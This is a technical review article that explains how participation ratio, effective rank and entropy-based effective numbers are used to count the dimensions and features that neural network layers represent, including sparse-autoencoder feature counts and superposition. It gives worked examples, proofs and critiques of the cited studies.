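# Participation ratio, effective rank and entropy as counts of the features a neural network represents

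## Effective numbers, activation covariance and features in superposition

The participation ratio, the effective rank and the exponentiated entropy each convert a list of non-negative quantities into an effective number, which is how many equal quantities would be as spread out as the unequal ones on the list. Ecologists, economists and physicists routinely use such numbers, and neural network researchers use them to estimate how much a layer represents.

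An effective number for a layer may count the dimensions that the layer's activity fills or the features (distinct properties of the input) that the network represents. The number of dimensions cannot exceed the number of neurons, N (the layer's width), but many researchers think the number of features can be far larger. They use the same formulas for both, so a count of 300 for a layer of 512 neurons means little unless we know which quantities it was calculated from.

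### Effective numbers

Ecologists encountered the problem of unequal shares when measuring the diversity of a community. A plain count gives a species with one member the same weight as the most common species. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, proposed a continuous family of measures that each estimate the effective number of species present and differ only in how much the rarer species add to the total.

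Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), explains why a count needs this form. A community of sixteen equally common species is, in the ordinary sense, twice as diverse as a community of eight. Shannon entropy, a very common index of diversity, is 4 bits for the larger community and 3 bits for the smaller. These values are the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the species of an individual drawn at random. Jost argues that entropy measures uncertainty and must still be converted into a number of species. His method, which works for any index, is to find the community of equally common species that has the same index value as the actual community, and count its species. For entropy the conversion is exponentiation, which gives 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16 species.

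The recipe leads to a single formula for most of the indices in use. If p_i is the share of species i, the effective number of order q, or Hill number, is

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where the sum runs over the nonzero shares. At order 0 every share contributes 1, and the result is the plain count of species. At order 2 the formula becomes 1/Σp_i². It has no value at order 1 but approaches a limit there, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), which is the exponentiated Shannon entropy. As the order grows without bound, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share. The participation ratio is the Hill number of order 2: for raw quantities x_i that do not yet sum to one, it reads (Σx_i)²/Σx_i².

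*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes a Hill number as the reciprocal of an average share. For example, if four species have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an individual drawn at random belongs to a species with a share of 0.7 with probability 0.7, and to one with a share of 0.1 with probability 0.3. The average is taken over these outcomes, and the order of the Hill number determines only the kind of average.

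| Order | Kind of average | Average share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | harmonic | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | geometric | 0.39 | 2.56 |
| 2 | arithmetic | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| infinite | largest value | 0.70 | 1.43 |

The effective number never increases as the order rises. For orders 1 and 2, this follows from the downward bend of the logarithm curve, which means that the average of the logarithms of some numbers never exceeds the logarithm of their average. In the example, the average of the logarithms is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.94, while the logarithm of the average is ln 0.52 = −0.65. The geometric average of the shares is therefore never above the arithmetic one, so its reciprocal, the effective number of order 1, is never below that of order 2. The same step, applied to the reciprocals of the shares, puts order 0 at or above order 1. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) credits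 Hill with observing that this ordering is the inequality between the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, proves the result for every order and shows that the effective number stays constant only if all the nonzero shares are equal.

The participation ratio of a list is never larger than its exponentiated entropy, and both lie between 1 and the number of entries. The gap between them can be wide or negligible, depending on the small shares. In Leinster's extreme example, there are eight species of great ape, but about 99.99% of the individuals are human. Order 0 gives 8, while orders 1 and 2 give values barely above 1.

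Changing the order can also reverse a comparison. Leinster cites data on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, which form 120 pairs. In at least 53 pairs, the site that is more diverse at one order is less diverse at another. A comparison of two network layers can reverse in the same way, so Leinster's advice to ecologists to plot the value at all orders instead of picking one would apply there too.

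Two more properties matter when the "species" are parts of a neural network. Jost recalls one that Hill called doubling, which means that if every species is split into two equal groups and each group is counted as a species, the effective number doubles at every order. The other is a limitation raised in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which objects that Hill numbers assume the shares are known and ignore similarity between species, so two nearly identical species add as much as two very different ones. Biologists can usually rely on a taxonomy to define species, but it is much less clear what the species in a neural network are.

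### The shape of a layer's activity

When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. The activations of a layer's N neurons are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space, and a large set of inputs gives a cloud of points. The cloud may be long in some directions and thin in others.

The covariance matrix describes the shape of the activation cloud. It is an N by N table in which the entry for two neurons is the average, over the inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. The diagonal holds each neuron's variance. The eigenvectors are N perpendicular directions, called the principal directions of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum.

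If two neurons each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, their activations mostly rise and fall together. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 9, along the direction in which both activations rise, and 1, along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. They sum to 10, the total variance, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The effective number is then 1.38 at order 1 and 1.22 at order 2, which means that the activity of the two neurons fills little more than one dimension.

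Rotating the axes does not change the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, so an effective number computed from them does not depend on how the activity lines up with individual neurons. The covariance of a layer of width N has exactly N eigenvalues, so no effective number of order 0 or above can exceed N.

### Features as directions

The features a neural network represents need not correspond to individual neurons. In the usual picture, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word, and the network represents it as a direction in activation space. If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words, gave early support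 for this picture, since the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give. Their working definition is that features are the properties that would have their own neurons in a sufficiently large network.

A space of N dimensions has at most N mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and this is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that measuring along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

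*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in a single neuron. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The neuron's activation is the first feature minus the second, so the two features have opposite directions. The estimate of the first feature is the activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. The estimate of the second is the size of the activation if the activation is negative and zero otherwise. These estimates are correct unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and both estimates are zero.

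With p = 0.05, both features are on for one input in 400, and the expected squared error, summed over both, is 2p² = 0.005. If the neuron represented only the first feature and the decoder always guessed "off" for the second, the error would be p = 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing the neuron gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer.

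This depends on both sparse activity and the decoder's ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero. Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder explains at most half of the variance of each feature in this code, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two, with overlapping directions. Without the ReLU, it never represented more than two. They interpret the small network as a noisy simulation of a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. The networks they studied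 were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

Overlap alone is too weak a criterion for counting features, because even a plane contains infinitely many directions. Shi and colleagues require both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. The number of features in a layer then depends on which decoders are allowed. A ReLU decoder can recover two features from the single neuron above if p is small, but a linear decoder cannot recover both if it must explain more than half the variance.

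### Sparse autoencoders

The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model, but the features of a trained language model are unknown, so researchers have to estimate their directions from the activations. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a plain version with three parts.

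- An encoder multiplies the N activations by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. The output is a list of D non-negative numbers, with D usually several times N.
- A dictionary holds D directions, one for each of those numbers. The SAE rebuilds the activation vector as the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its number.
- A sparsity penalty enters the training objective, which is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a constant λ times the sum of the D numbers.

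Each dictionary entry, together with its number, is called a latent. Since the dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons, there are many ways to rebuild the same activations, most of which would use many latents at once. The penalty pushes training towards solutions in which few latents are active on any one input, as one would expect of the underlying features if they are sparse. Dictionaries can be much larger than the layer. For example, Bereska and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers are 512 wide.

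A latent is an estimate of a feature. Bereska and colleagues list several ways the two can fail to match: a feature can split into several latents, several features can merge into one, a latent can play no part in the network's computation, or the dictionary can miss a feature. Splitting can inflate the count because, by Hill's doubling property, a dictionary that divided every feature evenly between two latents would double the effective number while the network stayed the same.

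### The formula and the list of shares

Any count of this sort involves two independent choices, the formula (in effect, an order) and the list of shares to which it applies.

The single neuron with two opposite features is enough to show this. Suppose the first feature is on for 9% of inputs and the second for 1%, never together, and an SAE has found exactly these two directions. One possible list is the covariance spectrum, which has one entry for one neuron. Another is the activation mass of the latents, meaning each latent's share of the total activation of all latents over the data. A third is the lengths, or norms, of the two feature directions, which are known here because the example specifies them. Elhage and colleagues use this norm to judge whether a toy network represents a feature at all.

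| List | Shares | Order 1 (entropy) | Order 2 (participation ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance eigenvalues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation masses of latents | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| Norms of feature directions | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of list always affects the count and alone determines whether it can exceed the width of 1, while the choice of formula matters only for the latents. The latents give 1.38 and 1.22, the same values as the two correlated neurons earlier, because the shares are the same. For the latents, these values describe how unevenly two features are active, rather than how variance is spread over two directions.

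The choice of formula is separate from the choice of quantities to apply it to. The participation ratio is usually computed from eigenvalues, and the new measure of Bereska and colleagues applies the entropy to latents. But the entropy of the eigenvalues is one form of the effective rank, and a participation ratio can also be computed over latents. Bereska and colleagues considered taking their shares from covariance eigenvalues and rejected the idea because the rank of a covariance matrix cannot exceed N. That objection concerns the use of eigenvalues and does not affect the entropy formula.

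Effective numbers can be used to count three different things. The participation ratio and the effective rank use the covariance spectrum to measure how many dimensions the activity fills. A newer approach takes the latents of a sparse autoencoder as stand-ins for the features and counts them by the entropy of their activation masses. If the feature directions are known, one can instead count features from the lengths and overlaps of those directions.

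## Counting dimensions of activity: participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio (PR) and the effective rank are spectral counts, meaning that researchers calculate them from a layer's covariance spectrum.

### The case for spectral counts

Spectral counts require very few assumptions. They can be computed without defining a feature or training a dictionary, so there is no dictionary size or sparsity penalty to choose. Rotating the axes doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the count is the same whether each neuron responds to one property or every neuron responds a little to all of them.

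This helps when researchers compare separately trained networks, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, faced this problem with five copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. They described the activations with several kinds of rank, most of which need a cutoff. A thresholded rank is the number of singular values of the activation matrix (one row per input, one column per neuron) above some fraction of the largest one. When each neuron's mean is zero, the squares of these singular values are proportional to the covariance eigenvalues. A cumulative rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold a given percentage of the variance, such as 90%. Truong and Phan also computed the PR, which they describe as threshold-free.

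Suppose a layer has covariance eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The top three directions hold 75% of the variance, the top four hold 87.5%, and reaching 90% takes all five, so the cumulative rank depends on the percentage chosen. The PR is 8²/(16 + 4) = 3.2 and requires no such choice. The plain rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, also has no cutoff but is nearly useless on noisy data. If five directions of a 512-neuron layer each have variance 1, and noise gives the other 507 a variance of 0.0001 each, the rank is 512 and the PR is 5.1.

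The researcher must still choose the order of the effective number, but can do so once, in advance, for all layers.

### From vibrating atoms to recorded neurons

The participation ratio comes from physics. A vibration in a solid can move nearly every atom or be localised to a few. If the numbers in the formula are the atoms' shares of the vibration's energy, the PR is the effective number of atoms that take part. Neuroscientists apply the formula to the covariance of neural activity, with principal directions in place of atoms. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) cites Bell and Dean (1970) for the term in condensed matter physics, and Gao and Ganguli (2015) and Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017) for its use in neuroscience.

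In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) used the PR to compare activity in the gustatory (taste) cortex of alert rats at rest and during tasting. They analysed 27 groups of three to nine neurons recorded at the same time. For each group, they compared the last five seconds of the interval between trials with the five seconds after a drop of sucrose, salt, citric acid or quinine reached the rat's mouth. A statistical model divided each trial into periods of steady firing. Each period contributed one point to the cloud, with the neurons' firing rates in that period as its coordinates. The PR averaged 2.6 between trials and 2.0 during tasting.

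These averages are not directly comparable, because there were many more trials without a taste and a small sample lowers the estimated PR. When Mazzucato and colleagues matched the number and length of the trials, the PR was still significantly lower during tasting, and it grew more slowly as the groups of neurons got larger. They suggest that activity between trials ranges over much of the available space, and that a stimulus at first confines it to a more stereotyped response. A lower PR does not imply that neurons carry less information, since here it fell while the activity carried information about the taste.

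The PR can also be calculated without the eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace of the covariance matrix C, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares is the trace of C², which is the sum of the squares of all the entries of C. Hence

PR = tr(C)² / tr(C²).

For two neurons with variance 5 and covariance 4, this gives 10²/(25 + 25 + 16 + 16) = 1.22, the value found earlier from the eigenvalues. The variances appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but the covariances appear only in the denominator, where they are squared. If the variances stay fixed, any correlation between neurons, positive or negative, therefore lowers the PR.

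Mazzucato and colleagues work out by how much. If N neurons have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then in units of the variance tr(C) is N and tr(C²) is N + N(N − 1)ρ², which gives

PR = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²).

The PR of N uncorrelated neurons is N, but with any correlation ρ it levels off at 1/ρ² as neurons are added. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to see in a plot of two neurons' activity, but it limits the PR to about 50 for 100 neurons and 91 for 1,000, and the PR stays below 100 however many neurons are added. If the neurons form Q clusters, with correlation only inside each cluster, the limit is Q/ρ². The PR of a large layer can therefore be far below the layer's width, which is the highest value it can take.

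### What a participation ratio leaves open

Mazzucato and colleagues describe the PR as roughly the dimension of the subspace that holds most of the variance, but the share that this many directions hold depends on the shape of the spectrum. With eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the PR is 3.2 and the top three directions hold 75%. If each eigenvalue in a long list is 0.9 times the one before, the PR is 19 and the top 19 directions hold 86%. If the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for 1,000 directions, the PR is 34 and the top 34 hold only 55%, so a researcher who used the PR to decide how many directions to keep would discard nearly half of the variance.

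The count also doesn't depend on the overall size of the eigenvalues. If they all become ten times larger, their shares and the PR stay the same. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors about each of 12 topics and converted the answers into vectors. "Time" was the least diverse topic by the average similarity between answers from the same model, and most of its metaphors compared time to a river. But it was the second most diverse topic by effective rank and the most diverse by PR, because the answers were tightly bunched but their small deviations from the river metaphor pointed in many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to measure how tightly the answers were bunched, so they did not use these two measures to rank the topics.

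Clouds of different shapes can have almost the same PR. In an illustration by Mazzucato and colleagues, points spread over a plane have a PR of 1.8, and points along two lines, one for each of two stimuli, have a PR of 1.7. The PR can therefore be close to 2 both for two features that are never active together, which produce two lines, and for two that vary independently and are often both active, which fill a plane.

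A single quantity can also produce a high count. For example, 100 neurons might represent the direction of an animal's head, each firing at the same fixed rate when the head points within its own hundredth of the circle and staying silent otherwise. If all directions are equally common, the covariance matrix has 99 equal eigenvalues and one that is zero, so the PR is 99, even though the neurons represent only an angle. The PR measures how many straight directions the cloud extends along, and a curved path can extend along many.

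The choice of inputs also limits the count. If a researcher averages the responses to each of K conditions, the cloud has only K points, which vary along at most K − 1 dimensions however many neurons there are. The average responses to four tastes therefore have a PR of at most 3. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, caution that recordings may often show low dimensionality because the experimental tasks are simple, since activity typically has more dimensions in complicated tasks or without any task. A low PR in a language model could likewise reflect a narrow choice of text.

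### The different meanings of "effective rank"

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, credit the effective rank to Roy and Vetterli (2007). It is the exponentiated entropy of the singular values σ_i after division by their sum:

effective rank = exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i), with q_i = σ_i / Σσ_j.

The effective rank uses order 1 instead of the PR's order 2, and computes shares from the singular values instead of their squares. A singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of activity along a direction, while an eigenvalue is the variance. If activity along one direction has ten times the standard deviation of activity along another, its share is ten times as large in the effective rank and a hundred times as large in the PR.

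Applying the same entropy to the eigenvalues instead of the singular values generally gives a different number, and "effective rank" can refer to either. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study of video models, avoids the ambiguity by reporting one measure based on the singular values and a separate "covariance effective rank" based on their squares.

Other authors use "effective rank" to mean the PR itself. Truong and Phan use it for the PR of a layer's activations, citing Gao and colleagues (2017) for the formula. Balduzzi also defines it as the PR, but of a system's Jacobian, the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, report the effective rank and the PR as two separate statistics.

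Clark and colleagues use the name "effective rank" for a different formula. They model the matrix of connection strengths in a recurrent network as a sum of simple patterns of connections, each with its own strength. Their effective rank is the PR of the pattern strengths, divided by the number of neurons. They show that the dimension of the network's activity depends on the connections only through this number and the overall variance of the connection strengths.

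The patterns can overlap, so this effective rank differs from the PR of the matrix's squared singular values. If the effective rank is x, that PR is x/(1 + 2x), again as a fraction of N. Clark and colleagues measured a PR of 0.18 for the central brain of the fruit fly, which has 18,028 neurons. This corresponds to an effective rank of 0.28. A matrix of independent random connections has a PR of 0.5, which the formula approaches as the effective rank grows without bound. Unlike an ordinary rank, this effective rank can therefore be larger than the size of the matrix.

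### Why the counts always come in the same order

The stable rank, which Gowda and Mittal report alongside the effective rank, is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. It equals 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance, so it is the effective number of infinite order. The spectral counts for the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 are as follows.

| Count | Calculation | Value |
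|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 8/4 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 8²/(16 + 4) | 3.2 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue form | entropy of the shares 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, singular-value form | entropy of the shares 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 4.76 |
| Rank | number of nonzero eigenvalues | 5 |

The singular values here are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the shares in the fourth row are more even than those in the third.

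This order holds for every spectrum, although some or all of the values may be equal. Let p_i be the shares of the nonzero eigenvalues and q_i the shares of the corresponding singular values.

1. The stable rank is at most the PR. No share exceeds the largest one, p_max, so Σp_i² is at most p_max Σp_i = p_max. Taking reciprocals reverses the inequality.
2. The PR is at most the eigenvalue form of the effective rank. These are the effective numbers of order 2 and order 1 for the same shares, and the earlier argument about averages of logarithms applies.
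3. The eigenvalue form is at most the singular-value form. Both have order 1, but their shares differ, so this step needs its own argument. Let S = Σq_i². The eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so p_i = q_i²/S, and therefore ln(q_i/p_i) = ½(ln S − ln p_i). Now average both sides, giving each direction the weight p_i. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, which on the left is ln Σq_i = ln 1 = 0. On the right the average is ½(ln S + H), where H is the entropy of the p_i. So H is at most −ln S, and exp(H) is at most 1/S. But 1/S is the PR of the singular values, which by step 2 is at most their exponentiated entropy.
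4. The singular-value form is at most the rank, because an effective number cannot exceed the number of nonzero entries on its list, and the two lists have equally many.

In the example, 1/S is 4.5, which lies between 4.0 and 4.76 as it should. All the counts agree if the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

The counts can react very differently to the same change. If one of 100 equal eigenvalues is doubled, the stable rank falls from 100 to 50.5, while the PR falls only to 99.0 and the eigenvalue form of the effective rank to 99.6. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) found a similar contrast in simulated spectra whose eigenvalues followed power laws of varying steepness, for widths from 100 to 5,000. Close to a flat spectrum, the stable rank changed much more steeply than the singular-value form of the effective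 rank. The singular-value form was consistently higher than the stable rank, as the proof requires.

A low stable rank can therefore mean either that one direction dominates many smaller ones or that there is almost nothing besides that direction. Gowda and Mittal separated these cases in 4,084 small networks trained on artificial regression tasks, tracking the narrowest layer of each. They classed a run as collapsed if it ended with a stable rank of at most 1.05 and an effective rank of at most 1.5. Only 0.9% of the collapsed runs reached a training loss below 0.001, compared with 41% of the runs in another group, where the stable rank stayed low but the effective rank ended above 1.5. The collapsed runs also had lower stable ranks, so the difference cannot be attributed to effective rank alone. The classification uses the ranks at the end of training, so it does not predict which runs will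 succeed.

### Effective rank as a measure of quality

RankMe (Garrido and colleagues, 2023) uses the singular-value form of the effective rank to judge networks trained on unlabelled data without testing them on labelled tasks. Such networks can collapse, with most of the variance in their activity confined to a few directions. Following Cover's theorem (1965), more useful directions should make it easier to separate classes of inputs with a linear classifier, so a high effective rank should go with high accuracy on later tasks.

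Arputharaj and colleagues tested this on 260 vision models and six image classification datasets. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's final-layer activations and measured the rank correlation between RankMe and the classifier's accuracy, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Across all the models, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 depending on the dataset. Within each of four families of architectures, it was usually much stronger, up to 0.94, and it was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset.

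Much of that relationship may come from the width of the layers. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the width, the correlation was significantly positive in only one of the 24 combinations and significantly negative in eight. Wider models tend to be larger and more accurate, and they can have a higher effective rank, so the raw measure could reflect model size. Arputharaj and colleagues also propose that entropy does not distinguish variance that is useful for a task from noise, so spreading variance over more directions raises RankMe whether or not that variance is useful.

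Most of the models in this test had learned from labelled data, a setting RankMe was not designed for. Garrido and colleagues also computed RankMe on the output of the projector, a small extra network that developers discard after training. Public releases seldom include the projector, so Arputharaj and colleagues used the layer before it. They therefore tested RankMe as someone choosing among downloaded models would have to use it.

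The results were different for the 32 models trained without labels, though this is a small sample. RankMe divided by the width correlated positively and significantly with accuracy on three of the six datasets, and undivided RankMe did so on two. The stable rank, called NE-Sum in the comparison, correlated significantly with accuracy on all six, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.89. Both measures are computed from the same spectrum, so the choice of formula affected whether the spectrum seemed informative.

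The most consistent predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimension, which is estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours rather than from the spectrum. It measures the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, even if the cloud is curved. Its correlation with accuracy over all models was negative on every dataset, from −0.18 to −0.76. The more accurate models therefore tended to have activity that needed fewer coordinates locally but, within a family, spread over more linear directions. Both can be true because a curved surface of few dimensions can extend in many directions, as in the example of the head-direction neurons.

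A smaller study by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues, which examined seven video and multimodal models layer by layer, also gives RankMe limited support. RankMe was the strongest of the study's geometric measures for classification and clustering, but it did not reliably identify the best layer.

### A participation ratio for a transformer

In the preprint *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured the PR of activity in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Oskin trained nine language models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a residual stream of width 768, on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. The models differed only in their random seeds, and five trained successfully. In those five, the PR dropped to roughly 10 in the middle layers, a little over 1% of the 768 available dimensions, and rose sharply to 70 or more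 at the last layer.

Oskin excluded runs from the averages if their final PR had collapsed, even if their loss looked ordinary, so the remaining models could not have had a very low PR at the last layer. This selection does not directly affect the low value in the middle layers.

Oskin also trained models under a pressure to make their intermediate layers directly readable as next-word predictions. This cut the effective dimensionality of the earlier part of the network from about 25 to 14, while next-word prediction and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the range of the ordinary models. Oskin treats this as a real loss that the benchmarks do not detect. However, the same result could also occur if much of the variance that the PR measures has little effect on what the model does, and these tests alone do not rule that out.

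Layers with very different spectra can have a PR of 10. The largest share of the variance is at least 10%, by step 1 of the proof, and at most 32%, because its square cannot exceed the sum of the squared shares, which is 1/10. If ten directions have equal variance and the other 758 have none, every spectral count is 10. If one direction holds 31.5% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the PR is still 10, but the eigenvalue form of the effective rank is 176 and the singular-value form is 733. Oskin's figure of roughly 10 is consistent with either spectrum, and telling them apart would require the full spectrum or a second count of lower order.

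## Counting features by the entropy of sparse-dictionary activations

A layer's covariance spectrum has only N entries, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have as many as the researcher chooses. The simplest way to count features with a dictionary is to count the latents that ever fire. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million fire. They caution that such figures describe the fitted dictionary and are not feature counts, since many latents probably overlap. A plain count also weights rare and common latents equally.

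Bereska and colleagues exponentiate the entropy of the latents' activation masses and call the result the number of effective features, F. They measure superposition as F/N, where N is the width.

### Superposition as lossy compression

Bereska and colleagues treat a layer as a communication channel through which the network passes its features to later layers. If the layer has too few neurons for those features, interference corrupts some of their values. They define superposition as this lossy compression.

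This definition requires knowing the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. They derive that number from Shannon's source coding theorem, which relates the entropy of a source to the shortest average code for its symbols. In their reading, transmitting a distribution with entropy H without loss takes at least e^H equally used channels. If this argument holds, which needs a separate test, F = e^H is the smallest number of neurons. A layer of N neurons is at the boundary when F/N = 1 and in superposition when F/N is above 1, which they describe as simulating F "virtual neurons" with N real ones. For example, five equally used features in two neurons give a ratio of 2.5.

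SAE research had already used the idea of compression in a different way. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the SAE itself as a lossy compressor. The active latents form a message that explains the activations, and a good SAE makes this message both short and accurate. Bereska and colleagues instead treat the network's layer as the compressor and use the SAE to find out what it has compressed. *Interpretability as Compression* also reports that optimising an SAE only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries. This matters for Bereska and colleagues' use of SAEs because a wider dictionary allows a larger F.

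### Calculating F

The calculation has seven steps.

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the N activations of the layer for each one.
2. Train an SAE on these activations, or load one that somebody has already trained. Bereska and colleagues usually use four times as many latents as neurons and a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1.
3. For each latent, add up its absolute activation over all the inputs.
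4. Divide each sum by the total over all latents. The results are the activation masses p_i, which sum to 1.
5. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.
6. Exponentiate it to get F = e^H.
7. Divide F by N.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four latents, whose summed activations are 40, 30, 20 and 10. The masses are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, and F is 3.6. The ratio F/N is 1.8. It would be 2 if the four latents were equally active.

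Language models and image networks produce many activation vectors for each input. In a language model, the sums in step 3 run over every token (a word or piece of a word) in every text. In a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, each position is a separate sample and N is the number of filters, so a filter that detects edges all over an image adds to the mass of one feature instead of counting as a new feature at each position.

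F can be far below the number of latents that fire. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most of the features are rarely active. Similarly, F is 54 if 40 latents share 96% of the activation equally and the other 960 share the remaining 4%. In a layer of 100 neurons, F/N would then be 0.54, which is below the boundary for superposition. But 1,000 features must overlap in 100 dimensions, so they can still be in superposition under Shi and colleagues' definition if a decoder recovers them.

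The procedure assumes that the latents correspond to the network's features. In support, Bereska and colleagues cite evidence that SAE latents causally affect a network's behaviour. But Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. The seven steps would produce an F for those dictionaries too, so F alone does not indicate whether the latents match anything the network uses.

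### Why the shares come from summed magnitudes

Bereska and colleagues could have based the shares on other properties of a latent, which would change the result. For example, over 100 inputs, latent A might have an activation of 1 on 60 inputs, and latent B an activation of 4 on 10 inputs.

| Basis of the shares | Latent A | Latent B | Shares | Exponentiated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed magnitude | 60 | 40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.96 |
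| Summed square | 60 | 160 | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.80 |
| Peak | 1 | 4 | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.65 |
| Number of inputs on which it fires | 60 | 10 | 0.86, 0.14 | 1.51 |

They object to squared activations because a few very large ones would dominate, to peak activations because they don't reflect how often a latent fires, and to the number of firings because it doesn't reflect how strongly the latent fires. They also considered using the SAE's weights, but the dictionary can contain directions that never become active, and the weight-based measure worked only in toy models.

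Bereska and colleagues' positive argument for magnitudes starts from how an SAE is trained. When the sparsity penalty is λ times the summed magnitude of all the latents, a latent with 10% of the activation mass accounts for exactly 10% of the penalty. They call the total a representational budget, and each latent's mass is the part that training has allocated to it.

The paper is wrong to claim that the optimal magnitude of a latent is proportional to its contribution to reconstructing the activations. Suppose the latent's direction has length 1, and let a be the length along it that the other latents leave unexplained. If the latent's activation is z, the squared error along that direction is (a − z)² and the penalty is λz. Their sum is smallest at z = a − λ/2, but the paper gives a/λ. With a = 3 and λ = 0.1, the correct optimum is 2.95, while the paper's formula gives 30.

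At the correct optimum, a latent with activation z reduces the squared error by a² − (a − z)², which equals z² + λz. With λ = 0.1, an activation of 1 removes 1.1 units of error and an activation of 4 removes 16.4, about fifteen times as much. A latent's contribution to reconstruction therefore grows roughly with the square of its activation, except when the activation is very weak. An analyst who wanted each latent's share of the reconstruction would use something close to squared activations. The remaining reasons to use magnitudes are that the penalty is proportional to them and that they limit the influence of outliers.

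Bereska and colleagues prefer entropy to other effective numbers because it is continuous, adds up over independent sets of features, reaches its maximum when all shares are equal, and gives the shortest possible code length. The logarithm of any Hill number of positive order also has the first three properties, so only the coding argument is a reason to choose entropy, which is the logarithm of the Hill number of order 1.

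### Testing the measure on toy networks

Nobody knows how many features a real network represents, so Bereska and colleagues validated F on toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, whose features are known. They trained 100 networks to represent 20 features with 5 neurons. The training objective gave each feature 0.7 times the importance of the one before. Sparsity varied across networks, from features almost always active to features active on one input in a thousand. After training, they collected 10,000 activation samples from each network, trained an SAE with 40 latents on them and calculated F/N.

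Reference values were taken from the toy networks' weights, which determine the length of each feature's direction and its overlap with the others. The entropy measure correlated with these values at 0.99 when applied to the weights themselves and at 0.94 when applied to the SAE's activations. The second figure matters more because only the activations would be available in a real network.

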